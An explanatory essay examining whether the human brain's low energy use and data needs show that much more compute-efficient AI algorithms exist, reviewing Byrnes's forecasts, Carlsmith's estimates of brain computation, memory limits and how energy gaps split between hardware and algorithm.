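# Does the human brain's efficiency show that far more compute-efficient AI algorithms exist?

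## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

The argument from brain efficiency concerns how much computing hardware human-level artificial intelligence needs. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, and a person learns to speak, reason and hold down a job from far less data than today's AI models are trained on. Supporters conclude that much better learning methods exist than the ones engineers now use. They add that such a method, once found, could run on chips that companies already own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's breadth of competence, would then appear in very large numbers at once.

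Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gave the argument its strongest recent form. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It has some 100 million repeating units of about six layers each. Nobody knows how it works, and the dozens of theories about it disagree. Still, one brain design, in eight billion copies, has produced farming, science and rockets, and the instructions for growing it fit in the human genome. Byrnes therefore treats the cortex as an existence proof that such an algorithm is possible. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems, which learn first by predicting text, lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He expects them to give way to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical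 general AI that uses the same learning principles as the human brain without simulating its cells.

Byrnes attaches numbers to this, and a reader needs a few terms to follow them. Compute is the amount of calculation a system performs, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP developers use to teach a model before anyone uses it. Running compute is the FLOP/s the trained model needs to operate at a given speed. Training and trained models both run on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that suit the parallel arithmetic of AI models.

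Byrnes guesses that human-level AI working at human speed would need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, both to train and to run. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what LLMs took in 2022. He compares against OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the brain-like learner would need at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 accelerators, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would take 23 days to do this, roughly in line with his expectation that developers with about ten such chips could finish in a couple of weeks. The same total spread over the billion or so seconds of a 30-year upbringing comes to 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a machine had to do as much computation as a growing brain does, his forecast would require the brain to compute at about that rate or less, and some published estimates are thousands of times higher. Byrnes bases his guess on his own views about what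 the brain computes and does not defend it in the essay.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, so governments that watch only the giant data centres would miss most of them. He expects that once a method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He also expects that the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level agents. This potential is called an algorithmic overhang, meaning the extra capability that existing chips would yield at once if someone found a much more efficient algorithm.

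Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whose scenarios of sudden takeover Byrnes partly defends, made a stronger claim. Byrnes reports that Yudkowsky considered human brains themselves "comically inefficient", and on that view a well-designed program might need far less compute than a brain does. In the classic version of the takeover scenario, a small team builds a superintelligence with very little compute, a "brain in a box in a basement". The existence proof shows only what brain-sized resources can achieve, so the claim that less would be enough needs a separate argument.

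### Human learning and the models of 2026

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares the view of writers on AI risk that people learn better than machines. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thinks evolution may explain the difference for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with eyesight that was probably good enough for the road at age five. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn those well too, so he suspects that humans simply have better machine learning. He called this proof that "it can be done", though he added that neurons may do more compute than researchers think. He said he had opinions about the missing principle but could not discuss them,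 so the interview gives his judgement but no method that others could check.

Patel applies the same idea to jobs in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel draws the opposite lesson, that employers value people because nobody has to build a training pipeline for every small task in every laboratory.

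Those remarks describe the models of 2025. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They also solve famous open problems in mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. The way the models learn has changed less. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and credits the gains mainly to more and better data. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, observe that most deployed systems still learn nothing from experience once training ends. So a 2025 statement that LLMs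 cannot do some task may well be out of date, even where the comparison of learning methods still holds.

### Three kinds of efficiency

Popular versions of the argument run together three properties that can vary separately:

- Energy efficiency is how much computation a physical device performs per joule.
- Compute efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability.
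- Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability.

Zador and colleagues, for example, mix energy and data comparisons in one passage on AI's inefficiency. They compare the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a frontier language model with the brain's 20 watts, and then a child who recognises dogs after a handful of examples with models that need, in effect, the whole internet. A watt is a rate of energy use, so the energy comparison needs a period of time. A 20-watt brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years, so one training run takes as much energy as about 9,500 such brains use in that time. But energy used equals the number of operations divided by the operations per joule, so this ratio alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm and how much from the hardware. The chips could account for all of it.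 Zador and colleagues blame both the hardware, which spends most of its energy moving data between memory and processor, and the models, which perform dense arithmetic at every step whatever the input.

Needing little data is also different from needing little compute. A program trained on one textbook a million times would need little data but a lot of compute. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. To turn that ratio into a claim about compute, we also need to know how much computation the brain does between one word and the next. The gaming-GPU forecast depends far more on that amount of computation than on the word count.

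### The premises

With the terms separated, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain achieves general intelligence.
2. It does so with modest compute and modest data.
3. Its advantage over present AI lies in its learning algorithm.
4. Researchers, or their AI tools, can find that algorithm.
5. The algorithm would run well on existing chips.
6. It would arrive before gradual progress has closed the gap.
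7. Therefore existing chips will at some point yield a large and sudden gain in AI capability.

Hardly anyone denies that people are generally intelligent, but the meaning of the phrase needs to be specified. Sutskever told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout life. Byrnes similarly uses the phrase to mean the ability to work things out, and his test is whether an AI could found a company and build it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. People do such things mostly in groups and with inherited know-how. If general intelligence in this sense belongs to societies more than to single brains, then a fair comparison has to count the computation of many brains over many generations, rather than that of one brain during one upbringing.

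The claim that the brain uses modest resources covers both compute and data, and each part faces a different objection. If Sutskever's reservation is correct and neurons compute much more than the usual estimates allow, an efficient algorithm could still exist, but running it might take a data centre. The world's chips could then run far fewer agents, and the overhang would shrink in proportion. The objection about data is that children also see, hear and touch. *The data black hole at the center of AI* grants that sensory experience might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. For a model that trains on 10 to 100 trillion, that would cut the gap to a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Patel replies that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data is unlikely to explain human intelligence.

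Even if people do learn from less, the cause might be something other than the algorithm. Size is one candidate, because larger networks need less data and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) in a frontier model. Patel tests this with the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, which expresses a model's prediction error L as a constant plus two separate terms, one for the number of parameters N and one for the amount of data D:

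L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Making the model's size, N, infinite removes only the middle term. For a model that starts with the best balance of size and data, this cuts the data needed to reach the same error by a factor of only about ten. Patel infers that humans are on "a different scaling curve". The calculation is evidence against size as the explanation, at least for networks trained the way they are now. It doesn't show whether the better curve would use less compute.

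Evolution is the other main candidate explanation for the brain's efficiency. Patel answers that the genome is too small to store a trained model, and suggests that evolution instead supplied good settings and good goals for learning. If those goals, or a body, or years of schooling account for most of the efficiency, then copying the brain's learning rule alone would not reproduce it. Developers would also have to supply what was missing, which might take a lot of data and compute.

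An existence proof doesn't show how to find the algorithm, and Byrnes admits that decades of work and billions of dollars have not revealed the one the cortex uses. To those who say that someone would have found it by now, he concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but replies that some inventions came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproven despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof in 2026 supports him in one respect, since it shows that a problem can go unsolved for generations and then be solved. But it fits badly with his expectation that LLMs would remain no more than research tools, on a par with code editors. The brain's efficiency will affect AI only if a human or a machine finds the algorithm.

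How fast a brain-like algorithm runs also depends on the chip. Brain circuits are sparse, meaning few neurons fire at any moment, and they send signals back and forth without a central clock. Zador and colleagues consider GPUs poorly suited to this kind of computation. An algorithm that needs few operations could therefore still run slowly on current hardware, and realizing the gain would require new chips. This is less of a problem for Byrnes's forecast, because the AI he predicts would share the brain's learning principles without simulating its cells. But until someone states those principles, nobody can measure how well they suit a GPU.

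The last premise is that much more efficient algorithms arrive before less efficient methods produce similarly capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects weaker and less efficient versions of any new method to come first, run on big clusters and combined with LLMs. Present methods could also reach the same abilities without ever becoming efficient. As Patel notes, a company can afford extremely inefficient training when it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. In either case, better algorithms would still cut costs, but capable AI would already be widespread, so there would be no sudden jump.

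### One gap, opposite conclusions

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, starts from the same gap in learning and concludes that AGI is far away. The central example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. By Bouchard's count, it needed 60,000 years of play against itself after imitating human games. A professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. This estimate deliberately overstates the professional's practice. Because it counts all of the player's waking hours since birth, it partly answers the common objection that such comparisons ignore what people learn before they start playing.

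Bouchard argues that more data and compute cannot make up for learning this slowly. For many skills the data do not exist. Privacy, for example, keeps recordings of psychotherapy scarce even for students of the subject. Other skills require a quick response to change. Bouchard reports that some top StarCraft II players suspect AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its few opponents at that level played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. That forecast rested partly on Bouchard's 2025 claim that no LLM had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, which the mathematical results of 2026 refute. The comparison of learning speeds does not depend on that claim.

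Byrnes and Bouchard both think that LLMs will not scale to AGI and that a basic idea about learning is missing. Byrnes sees danger in this because the idea might be simple and the hardware to exploit it already exists. Bouchard instead expects a long wait, because discoveries can't be scheduled and nothing suggests that this one will come suddenly. The size of the efficiency gap can't settle their disagreement, since it measures how much there is to gain, not how hard the idea will be to find. Their timelines differ less than their tone suggests. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that it would take 5 to 25 years and doubted that anyone would get there in under five.

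Patel takes a position between them in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and thinks people underrate what billions of human-like learners could do if they pooled everything they learned. But he expects AI's ability to learn on the job to improve in stages, perhaps reaching human level in 5 to 10 years, and he expects rival companies to copy each advance soon after it appears.

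## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Byrnes's forecast of human-level AI on one gaming GPU depends on how much computation it takes to do what a brain does. Nobody can measure that amount directly, so researchers estimate it from what they know about the brain's parts.

The adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that receive signals through branching extensions called dendrites and send their own through a long fibre called an axon. Pumps in a neuron's membrane maintain a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, which are junctions with other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's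 voltage. The expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. Experience changes the weights, and many neuroscientists treat them as the main place where the brain stores what it learns. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, and most estimates of the total number in the brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵.

A GPU has a FLOP/s rating because engineers built its circuits to add and multiply numbers, so they can count the operations. In a brain, voltages rise and fall and chemicals drift across gaps, but none of these events is a FLOP, and nothing marks where one arithmetic operation ends and the next begins. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) therefore estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. He compares this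 to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build a new one. The study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design could use fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

Carlsmith did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, though he suspects that those who agreed to talk leaned towards low figures. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and he gave less than a 10% chance that this requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much. Both figures assume that memory and data transfer keep up with the arithmetic.

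### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. At its centre is one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The lowest plausible inputs give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

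Many older estimates assumed that neurons average about 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that to be the average. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, which put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. By Lennie's figures, even 1.8 per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The experts tended to assume 1 to 10, perhaps partly because electrodes pick up active cells more readily than quiet ones. A rate of 10 would raise the top of the range to 10¹⁸.

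The number of FLOP per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, which is one addition. Eight-bit numbers would probably be precise enough for this, since most studies suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for reproducing that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers those 40 and allows for other complications. He adds up to another 100 FLOP per spike for learning. Simple rules for changing a weight take only three to five operations, and gradient descent, the method that trains artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one.

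A model must also compute when each neuron fires. If one operation every 10 milliseconds is enough, 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹³ FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the same firing patterns with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals, electric fields and the activity of non-neuronal cells called glia. Most of these are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

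The ranges for synapses, firing and learning are all roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Carlsmith says he began with one FLOP per spike, allowed for up to a hundred times more, and noted which models fit within that limit. The result also depends on counting computation per spike rather than per time step. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even without further detail. Skipping idle synapses seems reasonable while their weights stay fixed, but less clearly so if the chemistry of learning continues between spikes.

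### Estimates from function, energy and communication

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up from the computation the computer needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same research, applies this functional method to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, which he took to be the retina's job, needs 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so scaling up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, and the neural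 networks that best predict its output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what researchers think the retina computes, even though it is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system.

Estimates based on the visual cortex have the same problem. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This comparison overstates the network's abilities, because the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, and the network fails on some images that people find easy. Carlsmith treats estimates of this kind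 as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary arithmetic erases information. When a circuit adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, for example, the inputs can't be recovered, because 2 and 5 also add up to 7. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

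The real figure is probably far lower than the thermodynamic limit allows. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. He thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit allows, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. It could fail, for example, if a digital machine needs many operations to reproduce a physical process that takes the brain almost no energy.

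Finally, the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how many links in a network a computer can follow per second. It estimated that the brain can follow between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. In a handful of computers, the ratio was steady at about 1.7 billion links for every 10¹² FLOP, and applying it to the brain gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this estimate but hasn't vetted it. The ratio comes from machines with separate memory and processors, and there's no particular reason to expect it to hold for brains.

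### How complicated is one neuron?

Most of the argument for much higher figures concerns dendrites. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendritic spikes were five to ten times as common as spikes from the cell body. If each branch processes its inputs before passing them on, an estimate of one FLOP per spike could be far too low.

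Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why the extra computation might be small. A dendrite branches like a tree, so it can combine its inputs in groups but can't connect every input with every other. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step of 10 FLOP, which takes 1,010 FLOP in total. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, takes 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises about elevenfold. But this calculation counts every input at every time step. If synapses require computation only when a spike arrives, while branches need updating every millisecond, then 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor.

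In 2020 work that Carlsmith discusses at length, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large cortical neuron receiving random inputs. To predict the simulated neuron's spikes and voltage to the millisecond, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond of simulated activity. At two FLOP per step, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

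That total treats every neuron as if it were a large cortical one. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. Counting only the other 17 billion lowers the figure to about 3 × 10²⁰, still 300,000 times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

It is unclear whether the brain's abilities depend on all this detail. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound and think a much smaller one might be enough. The computation required also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a network with only two layers to account for 94% of the variation in another simulated neuron's behaviour. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teaching a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong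 evidence for high estimates of the brain's computation. Without it, the size of the network shows how hard the neuron is to predict. That may have little to do with what the neuron can compute, since a system such as a hurricane can take a supercomputer to predict without being able to run software.

Carlsmith's survey of earlier work also includes a 2015 estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s by the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers. Dettmers argued that the processing in dendrites makes a neuron resemble a small image-recognition network, and he attributed almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. A few people also live without a cerebellum, and some of them reportedly have near-normal intelligence, although others have severe impairments.

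### Emulating a machine and doing its job

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the same spike count but argues that it is too high. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because he thinks the higher figure wrongly gives every neuron the thousands of synapses found on large cortical cells. He also considers 0.1 spikes per second a better average than 1. One FLOP per spike seems ample to him, and he cites a model in which dendrites do little more than combine signals with logical ANDs and ORs. His resulting estimate is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

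He then argues that even this estimate is too high, because he expects that programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it for a GPU without simulating neurons at all. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also get the answer by simulating the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator, but that would be slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes divides his estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, and admits that he doesn't justify the number. That would leave 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, but he settles on 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

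On that basis Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run human-level AI at human speed. The forecast assumes that people already know how to build such a system and have had about three years to improve it. At the time, 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AI on a par with humans, which is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

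Emulating a machine in detail can take far more computation than the machine itself performs. Carlsmith imagines applying the mechanistic method to Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU with 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the method overstates its computing power by a factor of 200,000. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, although emulators good enough to play the same games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

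Some evidence suggests that neurons can be simplified in the same way. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions appears to use its membrane chemistry to take logarithms, multiply and add, all of which a computer can do directly. The network of Beniaguev and colleagues is also a simplification, and ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied. Groups of neurons may also be partly redundant, since recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons suggest that about ten variables describe most of their activity.

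But the analogy doesn't show how much less computation it takes to run the brain's algorithm than to simulate its physics. Engineers deliberately design chips so that most of what happens inside a transistor makes no difference to the result, and evolution had no need to separate the physics from the algorithm so cleanly. Some physical processes are also easy for a cell but take a digital machine much more work. Two electric currents add together when they meet, while a chip needs a whole circuit to add two numbers. Most importantly, only someone who understands the algorithm can avoid simulating the physics. Byrnes says his biggest doubt is that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with brute force.

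### Memory

A system with enough FLOP/s also needs enough memory to store its knowledge. One study of synapse sizes suggests that each synapse stores about five bits. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would give the brain about 60 terabytes of storage, roughly 2,500 times the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090.

Byrnes argues that the amount of useful information is far smaller. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge that a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He estimates that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and holds a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person does. That implies about one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for the whole, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, someone who permanently learned 100 bits every second for 25 years would store ten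 gigabytes. The brain might have more synapses than this storage requires because synapses also calculate, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations needs 1,000 synapses. The visual cortex also seems to learn the same edge detector separately for each part of the visual field, whereas an artificial network can learn it once and reuse it.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the upper limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books alone might take up three gigabytes or more. Byrnes also conceded that he had conflated useful information with storage capacity. A learner may need to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up, which would require far more capacity than storing what it ends up knowing. This matters most for an AI that keeps learning on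 the job.

He says the change hardly affects his forecast, but it does make the gaming-PC scenario less plausible. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read ten gigabytes 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit on the card. Byrnes replies that most memories are inactive at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a hint to recall something, so the system would rarely have to read everything.

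The AI researcher Jacob Cannell raised a deeper objection. As Byrnes reports it, compact storage requires extra computation, because the machine has to recompute what it could look up if it had more memory. If so, the low memory figure can't be combined with the low compute figure, because reducing one increases the other. Cannell estimated that training human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs rather than one, because of memory rather than arithmetic. A commenter on the post made a related point about running such an AI. A GPU reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers, and the commenter estimated that a brain-sized network with 10¹⁴ active connections per second would need about 100 RTX 4090s just to fetch its weights in time.

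Byrnes replies to Cannell that if the brain used its bulky storage to save computation, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The language-related tenth of the cortex would use ten times as much, 3 × 10¹² FLOP, in the third of a second that a thought might take. But the brain figure uses his upper bound. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of his estimate from counting spikes, the two are equal, and the commenter's estimate for GPT-3 was more than twice his. The comparison also assumes that GPT-3 and this part of the cortex do similar amounts of thinking. It doesn't refute Cannell, and the trade-off between memory and computation remains the least settled part of the case for a single GPU.

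### The estimates side by side

More recent work has to choose among these figures or avoid relying on them. Byrnes's 2025 forecast stayed at roughly one gaming GPU. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts how many AI systems with person-like traits will exist, partly from the total capacity of the world's AI chips. Converting that capacity into a number of individuals requires assuming how much compute each one uses. Shiller mainly counts individuals by the roles they fill, such as assistant or companion, and notes that a count of operations is useful only if one knows what the numbers mean.

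| Estimate | FLOP/s | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | Functional | The retina only detects edges and motion |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Mechanistic | Each spike at a synapse costs 1 to 100 FLOP, and idle synapses cost nothing |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10¹⁴ or less | Mechanistic, with a discount | Programmers understand the algorithm and need not simulate neurons |
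| Byrnes, 2025 | About 10¹⁴ (one gaming GPU) | Forecast | The cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that suits a GPU |
| AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Communication | Brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic |
| Retina networks, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | Functional | The networks do no unnecessary work |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10²¹ | Mechanistic | Neurons work like small image-recognition networks |
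| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2 × 10²¹ | Mechanistic | Every neuron needs a seven-layer network |
| Landauer's principle at 20 watts | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Physical limit | Each FLOP erases at least one bit |

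## What does the brain's twenty watts show about algorithms?

The energy gap between a machine and a brain is the product of two factors, the first set mainly by the algorithm and the second by the hardware:

energy ratio = (machine's FLOP ÷ brain's FLOP) × (brain's FLOP per joule ÷ machine's FLOP per joule)

Dividing the brain's FLOP/s by its 20 watts (20 joules per second) gives its FLOP per joule. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Strictly, this is the efficiency a computer would need to do the brain's work on 20 watts.

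For comparison, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPUs can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, according to Nvidia's specifications. These are peak rates, which real programs don't reach because chips have to wait for data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, therefore assumes a sustained 10¹² FLOP per joule. On that assumption, the brain does 50 times as much computation per joule. A program that needed the same number of operations per second as the brain would draw 1,000 watts on these chips instead of 20, and the whole difference would come from the hardware.

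If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, the brain achieves only 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, half the chip's sustained figure. Any energy advantage must then come from needing fewer operations. Starting from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that excludes the low estimates Byrnes prefers, Sharma writes that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient per joule than digital hardware.

### Splitting one training run

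The same division works for learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. A brain uses 5.3 megawatt-hours, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, in 30 years, so the training run took as much energy as 59,000 brains use in that time. In its list of key findings, Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other run it knew of. The two estimates imply 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Both estimates rely on vague public statements by xAI, so they could be far off.

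| Assumed brain FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per joule | Factor due to hardware | Factor due to number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 | 53,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 110 | 530 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 11,000 | 5 |

In every row the two factors multiply to about 59,000, so the energy gap is equally compatible with a vastly better algorithm and a barely better one. People who cite the twenty watts as evidence for a better algorithm have already assumed a low figure for the brain's computation. The last column also reflects factors other than the algorithm, since Grok 4 trained on far more text than anyone could read and covers more subjects than any one person, while a child's brain starts with whatever evolution supplied.

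### Where the brain saves energy

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on artificial networks with dendrites, cites figures of 20 femtojoules for a chip to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. In the brain, a synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the weight doesn't have to be moved.

In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell worked out what this would mean for a brain-sized network. If the weights take up 10¹⁵ bits and sit three centimetres from the processor, reading them all once takes 3,000 joules at 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. Doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only each neuron's output over such distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. A data centre can use less energy per request by fetching a weight once and using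 it for many users' requests, but a single agent running alone can't.

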